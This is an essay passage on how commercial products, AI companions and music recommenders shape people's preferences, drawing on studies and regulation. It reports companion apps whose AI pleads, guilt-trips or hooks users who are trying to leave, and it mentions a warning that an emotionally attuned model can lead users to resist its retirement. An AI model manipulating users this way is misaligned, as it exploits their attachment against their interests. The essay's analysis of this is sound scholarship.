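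Profit and harm can also occur without each other. A woman pays monthly for a language app that times its reminders for when she is most likely to give in. She keeps renewing, and three years later she reads Portuguese novels for pleasure. The company cultivated her love of Portuguese because doing so was profitable, but it would be silly to discount that love. Now suppose volunteers run a free chatbot about fasting, earning nothing and believing everything it says. It persuades a man with diabetes to want to fast for ten days. His doctor has good reason to oppose this preference, and learning that nobody profits from it shouldn't reassure her.

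A preference can be good or bad whether or not the influencer profits from it. A commercial interest is still a reason to check where the influencer's interests diverge from the user's, and it often indicates where to look. For example, a company that charges a monthly fee for an AI companion profits from a user's attachment whether or not the attachment keeps her from going to choir. If a friend looks into this and finds that she isn't giving up anything she cares about, the company's profit gives him no further reason to discount her preference.

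Part of Galbraith's worry applies even if every want that companies cultivate is harmless. Sellers spend money encouraging wants that somebody can charge for. A streaming service profits when people want more music, but hardly anyone profits when they want to walk in a public park. Over time, people could end up with plenty of acceptable wants and fewer of some better ones. Discounting the listener's love of ambient music would be a strange response, since that love doesn't harm the park, but a city that shared the worry could advertise its parks.

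### What European law forbids

The law mostly regulates the influence rather than the resulting preference. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Secretly steering a pensioner into a ruinous loan could meet the harm condition, but secretly steering someone to a $7 novel probably would not. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

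The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers selling to consumers by any means. It forbids misleading practices, including hiding that a message is commercial, if they are likely to change what an average consumer buys, whether or not they cause significant harm. It also bans paid placement in search results unless the company clearly discloses the payment. A chatbot that concealed its sponsor would therefore probably breach the directive. One that labeled its sponsored books would be much less likely to, even though the labels in the experiment made little difference to what people chose.

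The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with problems including manipulative design and unfair personalization. The Commission's 2026 work program scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of that year. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies do not have to comply yet.

Under the existing directive, consumers harmed by an unfair practice can seek compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or the end of the contract. The law doesn't require them to give back what they bought. A man who learns that a chatbot tricked him into buying a tent can return it, or he can keep using it and still complain about the company.

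## Attachment to companion AI that the companion was designed to produce

Once the man has decided to keep his tent, the company that tricked him has no further power over him. But the company that made the companion user's app still runs it, and can change how it talks to her or shut it down. The company also chose many of the features that made her attached to the app.

### What makes a companion feel like someone

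Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. A language model had judged that teenagers probably wrote them. The researchers trace the feeling of a two-way relationship to three features of the software.

One reason users become attached to companion AI is that its replies come at once and fit what they have just written. One user described getting support when they needed it, without waiting for permission or an appointment. Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) gave similar reasons for staying with AI partners, saying the partners were always available, took little effort and never made them feel like a burden.

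A shared past also builds attachment. A companion that remembers last week's argument seems to be the same companion this week, and users try to preserve this continuity by correcting it when it forgets details and by copying old conversations. After an update changed one character's personality, its user felt that the character had died.

The last is apparent selfhood. A steady name, voice and personality, along with expressions of concern, make it seem that someone is there. Users can feel this without believing it. One user knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it.

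Some companions express needs of their own, which makes that guilt easier to understand. When one user mentioned going away for a while, the character responded as if it were upset. This feature is harder to defend than the others. Friends also answer each other and remember details of each other's lives, but a friend who says she will miss someone usually will, and nobody has shown that a companion app misses anyone.

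The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. It also can't show which feature contributes most to them.

### Appeals at the moment of leaving

Some AI companions express need when the user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user. In 200 conversations with each app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

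By this measure, 59% of replies were manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Those who got a friendly farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those whose chatbot said it had one more thing to say stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a second experiment, the same farewell made people more curious about what the chatbot would say next, but they didn't expect more fun from continuing. In the first experiment, about three quarters of the people who replied to a manipulative farewell repeated that they were leaving.

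The participants had known the chatbot for 15 minutes, so the experiments show that an appeal can delay someone, but not that it makes them attached. A single delay of a minute or so is trivial, but it would matter more if the companion user's app delayed her every week just as she was leaving for choir.

The hook was also the tactic people minded least. When other participants read the exchanges, needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app, but the hook did not. A company that tracked cancellations would therefore have a reason to drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the hook.

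### Two trials of four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

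Among people who used the chatbot for equal lengths of time, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used text. But people with the engaging voice talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and longer use was associated with more dependence. Comparing people at equal lengths of use therefore leaves out any dependence the voice causes by getting people to talk longer. The heaviest users were also lonelier, but they weren't assigned to heavy use, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

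Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of an open model to make five versions of a chatbot, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and took a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were emotional or political, and whether the model could see earlier ones.

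People who talked to the warm versions felt about 10 points more understood, out of 100, than people who talked to the cold ones, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. The effect was strongest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest put people off somewhat.

Memory mattered less than the teenagers' posts suggest. Access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, and people found the warm versions more personal even without that access. Perhaps memory matters more after two years than after four weeks. A warm manner may also produce much of the effect that users credit to memory.

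### Wanting it more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the pull toward having it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may want his twentieth cigarette of the day more than he wanted the first and enjoy it less.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of this separation. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions. People who had used the warm versions also had a stronger wish for future AI companionship at the end of the month. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used the cold ones.

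The researchers grouped participants by how their ratings of liking and wanting the chatbot changed. Both rose for 45% of participants, while 23% came to want the chatbot more and like it less. Giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one increased the second group's share by about four percentage points, so most people in that group would probably have been in it with a cold chatbot too. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been the ordinary sadness people feel at the end of something enjoyable, such as a holiday.

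When a user comes to want a companion app more while enjoying it less, that counts against the want in a way that her friends' disapproval can't. Her friends judge the app by their own view of friendship, which she may not share. But suppose she rated her evenings with the app 8 out of 10 in January and hardly minded missing one, and by June she rates them 5 and feels restless if she misses one. Her wish for tonight's conversation is now stronger but a worse guide to how good the evening will be, and the evidence for this comes from her own experience.

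Falling enjoyment alone doesn't make a want suspect. A man may enjoy visiting his father in a nursing home less each month and still want to go more, and nobody thinks his wish is suspect, because he goes for his father's sake. Excitement fades in good marriages too. Kirk and colleagues respond to this comparison that in a healthy relationship something else grows as the novelty wears off. In their trial, the feeling of being understood fell over the month, and fell faster with the warm versions. So wanting something more while enjoying it less counts against the want when nothing else the person cares about has replaced the enjoyment.

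The companion user says that her evenings are better with the app. If so, she likes using it as well as wanting to, and this objection doesn't apply to her. She could check by writing down how she feels at bedtime for a few weeks, including some nights without the app.

### Replika and GPT-4o

Roughly half the users of Replika, a companion app, treat their companion as a romantic partner. According to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company in February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

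On Reddit forums about Replika, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which argues that relationships with AI companions carry moral weight, reports that the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. People who post on these forums are probably more devoted than most users. In a survey of 101 of them, respondents felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member.

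GPT-4o differs because OpenAI offered it as a general assistant. Its warmth may come more from training on people's approval than from any plan to create companions. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed a personal attachment and 13% described relying on the model, for example at work. Many also objected that OpenAI had given users no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about users in general.

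OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* describes a woman called Rae who began by asking the chatbot about diet and skincare after a divorce and held an online wedding with it months later.

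### The case for the attachment and the case against

People in love also shape each other's desires, often on purpose. A man learns which jokes make his girlfriend laugh, wears the shirt she likes and remembers her sister's birthday, partly so that she will want him. She comes to want a life she had never considered. Few people would discount her love because he tried to produce it, or tell her that her grief isn't real if he leaves. A defender of companion users can argue that their attachment shouldn't be discounted just because the companion was designed to produce it, and that their grief at losing the companion is real too.

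The comparison fails in an important respect, because the man's girlfriend can infer from his efforts that he wants her, but a user can't infer the same from a companion app's plea to stay. If her attachment depends on believing that the app needs her, it depends on a claim she has no good reason to accept, as the voter's support for the road charge did. This objection applies to only part of what users feel. Many know they are talking to software and want to go on because the conversations help them or make them laugh.

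Another difference is that the maker keeps control of the companion. Lovers can also leave each other, but each usually has a lot to lose, whereas the company loses only a subscription when a user leaves. One user described by Namvarpour and colleagues kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Such dependence makes users easy to exploit, which is a good reason to restrict what companies may do to them but not to discount their attachment.

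Some critics see the protests as evidence of a problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. But people oppose losing anything they are attached to, and some of the protesters had ordinary work-related complaints. The warning is still relevant to how OpenAI should interpret the petition, because a signature, like a thumbs up, is better evidence that someone liked the model than that the model was good for them.

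### The claim to keep it and the claim not to lose it overnight

A user who protests may be claiming that the company should keep providing her companion, or only that it shouldn't end the relationship in a way that hurts her. The first claim is weak, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. A man who has loved the same café for thirty years can't require the owner to keep it open, even though his love would pass any test of authority. The user's claim is weaker still if she no longer enjoys the conversations or stays mainly out of guilt.

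A user's claim not to be hurt by the sudden loss of a companion depends on how vulnerable she is and who made her vulnerable. Consider a doctor who has prescribed sleeping pills to a patient for years and now thinks they do more harm than good. The patient's craving gives the doctor little reason to continue, but stopping abruptly would be dangerous, so the doctor ought to reduce the dose slowly. The duty falls to the doctor because the doctor wrote the prescriptions. Similarly, when a company builds a companion to make users attached, their attachment is a weaker reason to keep it running but gives them a stronger case for a careful ending. A café owner who closes owes his regulars less, because he never pressured them to stay when they wanted to leave.

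Companies have handled this very differently.

| Withdrawal | Warning | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Seven weeks later, those who had joined before February 1 could restore the old version |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Paying users got the model back within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Switch to a newer model |
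| A Chinese platform's custom companions, July 2026 | 12 days | Save screenshots, or move selected chats to a separate app |

The last row comes from 姜 (2026), *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), which follows several users in China. One, who runs a hotpot restaurant, knew when her companion would be deleted but had been too busy to think about it. She was discussing dinner with the companion when the app showed a notice that it had been deleted. A graduate student tried to move hers but couldn't export any conversations because somebody else had created the character.

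Even a complete export may not bring a companion back. Rae moved her companion to a platform she had built and found the new version different, like someone who had returned from a long trip. A company can't promise that the companion will survive, but it can give people time, let them keep the conversations, and avoid last replies that read like a rejection, as Replika's did.

Some GPT-4o users want more than this. In October 2026 the campaign was still going, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and OpenAI was about to close the earliest version that developers could still use. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model, without its training data or methods, so that people could run it themselves. That would cost OpenAI little to maintain, but anyone could then run the model without the company's safeguards, and several wrongful-death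 lawsuits mention GPT-4o. That risk is a reasonable ground for refusing to publish a model, but it doesn't excuse withdrawing one without warning.

If a companion is encouraging someone to harm herself, withdrawing it slowly could be worse than withdrawing it suddenly. The company should then withdraw it at once and focus on helping the people affected.

### Teenagers

A fifteen-year-old's wish to keep her companion is weaker evidence of what is good for her than an adult's wish would be, and deserves less weight for that reason. She has little experience of friendship or love to compare it with, and the companion may be supplying the standard by which she judges it. One of the teenagers' posts describes this happening to a user who got most of what they wanted from a chatbot and whose expectations real people now found harder to meet. In other posts, chatbots continued making sexual advances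 after users refused or gave their age, and someone still learning what a refusal means shouldn't have to learn it from such chatbots.

Teenagers also benefit from companions. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with anyone else, and another practiced telling a crush how they felt before doing so in person. Some accept sensible limits and a ban on sexual material but object to losing all access at once. One had used an app to cope with mental health problems until a new age limit ended access. Adults may reasonably overrule a teenager's wish to keep a companion, as they overrule many of her other wishes. But her claim to have the relationship ended carefully is at least as strong as an adult's, because she has fewer other sources of support.

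### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services and to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires break reminders at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. Neither law forbids designing a companion to make people attached or sets terms for withdrawing one.

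China's rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, go further. As 姜 reports, they forbid services from flattering users excessively or inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that harm users' real relationships. They also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. On the day the rules took effect, at least two major platforms removed all their users' custom companions, including adults'.

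Some of these users have since complained to the platforms or sued them. Many insist that they were never emotionally dependent and are only defending their digital intellectual property. They may be right about the property, but a user who denies being attached can hardly argue that the company owed her a gentler ending because of her attachment.

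## Taste formed by recommenders and taste formed by critics

The companion user could lose her app overnight, but the listener would still love ambient music if her music service closed tomorrow. People also keep tastes they picked up from critics, editors and radio presenters after those guides are gone, and hardly anyone thinks less of a taste because a critic encouraged it. Some philosophers have thought that good critics improve people's tastes. If they are right, the listener's taste may lack something because it came from a recommender rather than a critic.

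### Who counts as a good judge

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to reconcile two common opinions. People say there is no disputing about taste, yet they would laugh at anyone who ranked a forgotten minor poet as Milton's equal. He argued that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, notice fine details, have long practice with an art, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice.

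Hume illustrates the ability to notice small details with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

John Stuart Mill required less of his judges. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both would choose. These judges must be able to enjoy both pleasures, but they don't need a fine palate. Mill warned that people easily lose the capacity for the higher pleasures.

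The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought this kind of authority helped keep the upper classes in place. *Distinction* (1979) drew on surveys of more than 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. University teachers and artists tended to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers more often chose *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that children in educated families pick up an ease with art at home, which schools and critics mistake for a natural gift. Good taste therefore lets parents pass on their social position in a form that looks like merit.

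Bourdieu's objection explains who gets to be a judge, but it doesn't show that the judges are wrong about what they hear. In Hume's story, the key was in the cask however the two men had learned about wine. The objection is stronger against the idea that agreement among judges sets a standard, since people with the same upbringing may agree because they share the same prejudices. It also weakens Mill's test wherever only the rich can afford to try both pleasures.

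### Predictions from similar listeners

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the reactions of people with similar records. Suppose three people have rated an album that the listener hasn't heard. The first, whose past ratings are very close to hers, gave it 5 stars. The second is fairly similar and gave it 4. The third has almost nothing in common with her and gave it 1. If their similarities to her are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, a simple version of the method predicts her rating by weighting each of theirs by similarity:

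(0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 4.4

The ordinary average of the three ratings is only 3.3. The calculation doesn't use any description of the music. Large services use more elaborate methods based on the same idea. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) explain how Spotify identified similar songs from more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. The system treats two songs as similar if people often put them in the same playlists.

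The listener's feed predicted that she would keep listening, whereas a critic would have told her that the music was good. The prediction applies no standard of quality, so it involves no snobbery. But it can't be checked by examining the music, only by her own reaction, which the recommendation may have changed.

### How far other people sway a listener

Any comparison needs a measure of how much listeners influence each other without a recommender. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) provides one. Its 14,341 participants used a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started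 with no downloads in each world.

In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among people who chose independently. Which songs became popular also varied between worlds. The songs that did best with independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed the songs by number of downloads instead of in random positions, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

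So a fan of the biggest hit in one world might never have played it in another, because different people had arrived first. No company was tailoring anything to her. But the experiment recorded downloads, and people may download a popular song out of curiosity without coming to love it. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where critics and marketing also play a part.

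Later experiments came closer to measuring liking. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people a recommender's supposed prediction of their rating before they watched a television program. In one experiment, described in the slides *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, the prediction was artificial and either high (4.5 stars) or low (1.5). People rated the program immediately after watching, and their ratings moved toward the number they had seen. The effect grew steadily with the size of the distortion and depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

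In further experiments with songs, participants saw star ratings that they believed were based on their own past preferences, but the researchers had generated the ratings at random. Each extra star raised the price participants would pay by 12 to 17% on average, according to the researchers' account on The Lowdown Blog (2018). Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) gives 10 to 15%. Because participants had to say how much they would pay, these results make it less likely that the number in the earlier experiment changed only what people wrote down, not how much they enjoyed the program.

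Paying more for a song with a high predicted rating is sensible if the service predicts honestly and the buyer isn't sure what she thinks. But when the predicted rating inflates her liking and she reports that liking to the service, the prediction looks accurate, as the predictions did in the jazz loop, and the service recommends more of the same. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that displaying the rating graphically reduced this bias but did not remove it.

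None of these experiments included a critic, and a newspaper critic's five-star rating may well have a similar effect. But readers know that the rating is someone else's opinion. A prediction of a listener's own reaction is harder to disagree with, because if she dislikes the song, she may wonder whether she was paying attention.

### Asking the guide why

Suppose a critic praises an album because the bass stays quiet until the last verse. A reader can play the album, listen for the bass, and decide that the critic is right or that the effect is a gimmick. She can do this without meeting the critic because the reason is in the review.

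A feed might show the listener that it chose a song because she played another one last week. That explains how the song reached her, but not what to listen for in it. A chatbot can write something that reads like a review, but the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with why the system picked that album.

Like recommenders, most people who shape a listener's tastes don't give reasons. A radio presenter usually announces the title and plays the song, and the listener's older cousin probably just said a band was brilliant. Critics differ from nearly everyone else who shapes people's tastes because a listener can question them. Anyone who objects to the listener's feed because it can't be questioned would have to object to the cousin's influence for the same reason.

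A guide's reasons matter most when someone relies on the guide's word. A man who tells his friends that a composer is important because a critic said so needs the critic's reasons. A listener whose feed played her the composer's music has heard it herself, and what she likes about it doesn't depend on why the feed played it.

### Learning to hear more

Good criticism can also change what people notice. Someone who has read that a song's bass line enters late may start to hear where the bass enters in other songs. Hume thought this kind of practice and comparison made someone a good judge.

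Following guidance too closely also has a drawback. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen imagines a museum visitor who always follows the audio guide. He looks at the paintings it mentions, finds the details it points out, and accepts its verdict only once he can see the qualities for himself. But he never looks for anything else or forms an opinion about a painting without a guide. His judgments may be perfectly good, yet Nguyen thinks he is missing something important.

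Nguyen's explanation is that we try to get our judgments of art right mainly for the sake of trying. A marathon runner aims for the finish line, but taking a taxi there would defeat the purpose of running. Adopting an expert's verdict on a film defeats the purpose of judging it in the same way. We happily defer to doctors because the point in medicine is to get the right answer.

By this standard the listener's feed does better than the audio guide in one respect, because it chose the albums but left her to judge them herself. Nguyen thinks we should use experts in roughly this way, to direct our attention but not to judge for us.

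Good critics choose works that reward close attention, while a feed selects for songs that people don't skip. Brian Eno, who popularized the term "ambient music", wrote in 1978 that such music should be as ignorable as it is interesting. A streaming service records the same completed play whether the listener was listening closely or washing the dishes.

Guides also differ in what happens after someone dislikes a piece. Nguyen describes finding a rap album repetitive and then hearing from a friend with a good ear that he has missed its subtle groove. He shouldn't simply adopt her opinion, but he now has a reason to listen again. When a listener skips a song, her recommendation feed will probably play her less music like it, so she may never find out if she misjudged the song.

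*Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* argues that Nguyen's theory misconstrues the value of aesthetic belief and conflicts with the restrictions on relying on other people's testimony about art. The theory also doesn't seem to fit every use of music. A woman who wants something pleasant on while she cooks isn't trying to reach a correct judgment. *Art as a Shelter from Science* explains that Nguyen compares the norms of appreciation to the rules of a game. Someone who isn't playing hasn't broken the rules, so we can say that the woman would get more from ambient music by listening closely, but not that she has no real taste for it until she does.

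### Wider or narrower

People often fear that recommenders keep them listening to a narrow range of music. To investigate, Anderson and colleagues analyzed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users in July 2019. They measured how similar each person's songs were to the average of everything that person had played. Someone who plays only one kind of song scores close to 1, and the score falls as the songs become more varied.

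They then compared two kinds of listening by paying subscribers. "Organic" listening covered songs that users had searched for, saved or found on other users' playlists, and "programmed" listening covered radio stations and playlists that Spotify had put together. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less varied. Users whose listening was more varied in July 2019 than a year earlier tended to have moved away from programmed music.

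These are associations, and they may arise because people turn to a playlist when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they feel adventurous. The programmed category also included playlists by human editors, so we can't tell from the study whether algorithms or editors were responsible. The study compared programmed listening with organic listening, not with how people listened before streaming. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Datta and others in which people who took up streaming listened to more music and a greater variety of it.

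*Follow the Guides* (2021), which studied another streaming service, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push people's listening in opposite directions, depending on the kind of user. Researchers still debate these effects, and *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption* (Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth, 2025) examined them again at several scales. Scale matters because each person could be hearing a narrower range of music while the population as a whole hears a wider one.

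Spotify may not gain from narrowing people's tastes. Among equally active users, subscribers with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, and free users with varied listening were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. That could be because keen music lovers both listen widely and stay. But if variety keeps people subscribed, the company has a commercial reason to widen what they hear.

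Critics don't always widen people's enjoyment either. Nguyen recalls being content with fast food and frozen dinners. After traveling with a friend who knew about food, he came home to a small town where he no longer enjoyed most of what he could buy. He thinks his aesthetic life had improved anyway, and he may be right.

All of these studies measure what people play, which can differ from what they are able to enjoy. The listener now plays little except ambient music, but she could go to a gig to find out whether she still enjoys guitar bands. If she does, her feed has added a taste to the one she had, and if she doesn't, it has replaced one narrow taste with another.

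### Mistakes that everyone shares

A critic who can't hear what is good about disco will mislead all her readers in the same way. When a whole country gets its opinions from a few critics, it also picks up their blind spots. Those critics may share the same ones, since on Bourdieu's account they probably grew up in similar homes.

Ratings from the public have a related problem. In *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026), participants who were either under 30 or over 50 chose between two paid pop-culture quizzes and a safe payment. In one version of the experiment, the same quiz was easier for both age groups, while in the other, each group did better on a different quiz. Each version had 14 separate markets of 30 people, who arrived one after another and saw the average of the ratings so far.

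When the same quiz suited everyone, ratings raised people's earnings. When different quizzes suited different age groups, ratings left average earnings unchanged but moved money toward whichever group the early ratings happened to favor. Earnings rose when each group saw only its own members' ratings, and also when an algorithm gave personalized recommendations.

The quiz had right answers and a cash prize, so it is only an analogy for music, but it suggests that the best guide depends on whether people want the same things from an album. If they do, a critic or an average rating can help all of them. If they don't, a single verdict helps those who share the judge's taste, and a prediction based on people with similar taste is more useful.

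Among people who chose the quiz that suited them, those who had followed the algorithm's advice earned less than those who had seen ratings from their own age group. Bohren and colleagues suggest this was because the algorithm had learned about each quiz only from people who had chosen to take it, and they weren't typical. Similarly, a music recommender learns little about whether people who never play a song would like it.

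Personalized mistakes are less likely than a critic's to mislead everyone at once, but they are harder to correct. When a famous critic dismisses disco, other critics who have heard the same records can write replies, but nobody else is in a position to notice when a feed wrongly predicts that a listener would hate flamenco.

### Freedom from gatekeepers

A defender of recommenders can argue that they freed listeners from the people who used to decide what was worth hearing. Before them, a boy in a small town who would have loved throat singing had to hope that a radio programmer, a record shop and a magazine editor would each give it space, though few of their customers wanted it. Collaborative filtering can recommend it to him as long as some people somewhere like throat singing and share his other tastes. He doesn't have to know which artists critics approve of, or feel ashamed of liking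 others.

Much of this is right. The critics Bourdieu described could make a man feel that his love of *The Blue Danube* was a failure of education, and a playlist doesn't do that. The quiz experiment also supports personal advice where people really differ.

Still, the gatekeepers were sometimes more adventurous than their reputation suggests. *Follow the Guides* compared users' streaming with the programs of popular French radio stations and found that radio usually repeated itself more but often played more songs by less popular artists. A radio programmer can decide that people ought to hear something they have shown no sign of wanting. Streaming services still have gatekeepers too, since they employ editors to compile some of their most prominent playlists.

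Collaborative filtering could also reproduce the class differences that Bourdieu described, even without critics. Suppose a docker's son has a listening record like those of other dockers' sons, partly because they grew up with the same music. The system will recommend what they like. If none of them plays Bach, he may not hear any, although he might have loved it, and nobody wants a kind of music before hearing it, as Hayek said of novels. A snobbish teacher would have made him feel small, but she would also have played him the *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Recommenders spare people that contempt but may still keep them within the limits of their upbringing.

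### When only enjoyment is at stake

None of this gives us much reason to discount the listener's taste. Her feed exposed her to music that guitar fans seldom look for, even though it couldn't give her reasons and may not have taught her to listen carefully. She has also spent years with both ambient and guitar music, so if she can still enjoy both, she is a competent judge, on Mill's test, of which gives her more pleasure.

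Hume would probably have left her alone too. He thought some differences in taste come from age and temperament, and that arguing people out of them is useless. He wrote that a young man prefers Ovid, and may prefer Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

A person's authority over her own taste is easier to establish when only enjoyment is at stake, because she has most of the evidence about what she enjoys. If following her feed was a mistake, the harm is some dull evenings. She may be missing music she would love more, but so is everyone, and she can look for it by trying other music.

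Responses to AI-generated music show that people can care about more than the sound. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners who heard one AI-generated song and one human-made song did no better than chance at telling them apart when the pair was random, but they could when the two songs were very similar. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), participants who strongly opposed AI in music still preferred the AI-generated pieces 66.7% of the time, apparently because they mistook them for human work.

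These people may still mind AI music, even though their choices are good evidence of which sounds they like. They may object because of musicians' jobs, or because they want to hear from another person, and a blind test can't refute either objection. A friend who secretly filled their playlists with AI-generated songs would give them sounds they enjoy while ignoring something else they want.

Knowing who or what made a piece of music sometimes changes how much people enjoy it. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reviews earlier research, including one study in which people rated the same pieces lower after learning that AI had composed them, and others in which the supposed composer made no consistent difference. One of the latter used electronic music, and the proposed explanation was that the genre already sounds like AI. If the listener discovered that some of her favorite albums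 had no human composer, she might well enjoy them as much as before. But if part of what moved her was the thought of somebody alone in a studio, she would have lost a reason for her taste, much as the voter did when he learned that the hospital figure was false.

Her taste also needs more support when she uses it to make decisions for other people. Loving ambient music is enough reason to play it at home. If she joins the committee that books music for a city festival and argues that guitar bands aren't worth booking, the other members can fairly ask what she has compared, what she hears in the music, and whether she has listened to any guitar bands in the last two years.

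## What a system can learn from preferences it helped to create

The listener's music service also infers her taste from what she plays and uses it to choose what to play next. This makes it a simple value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from their behavior or statements and acts on the inference. More capable value learners might manage her calendar or advise her on a job offer. All value learners face a difficulty when their own actions helped produce the behavior they learn from. Personalized assistants mostly don't account for this. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they try to satisfy whatever preferences they currently infer.

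### Correcting for promotion

Suppose the service offers two albums, A and B, and considers it equally likely that the listener prefers either one. When it displays them side by side, people who prefer A choose A 90% of the time, and people who prefer B choose A 20% of the time, perhaps out of curiosity. If she chooses A, the probability that she prefers it is:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82

Now suppose the service puts A at the top of the screen and hides B in a menu. People who prefer A now choose it 95% of the time, but so do 80% of those who prefer B. If she chooses A, the probability is only:

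0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

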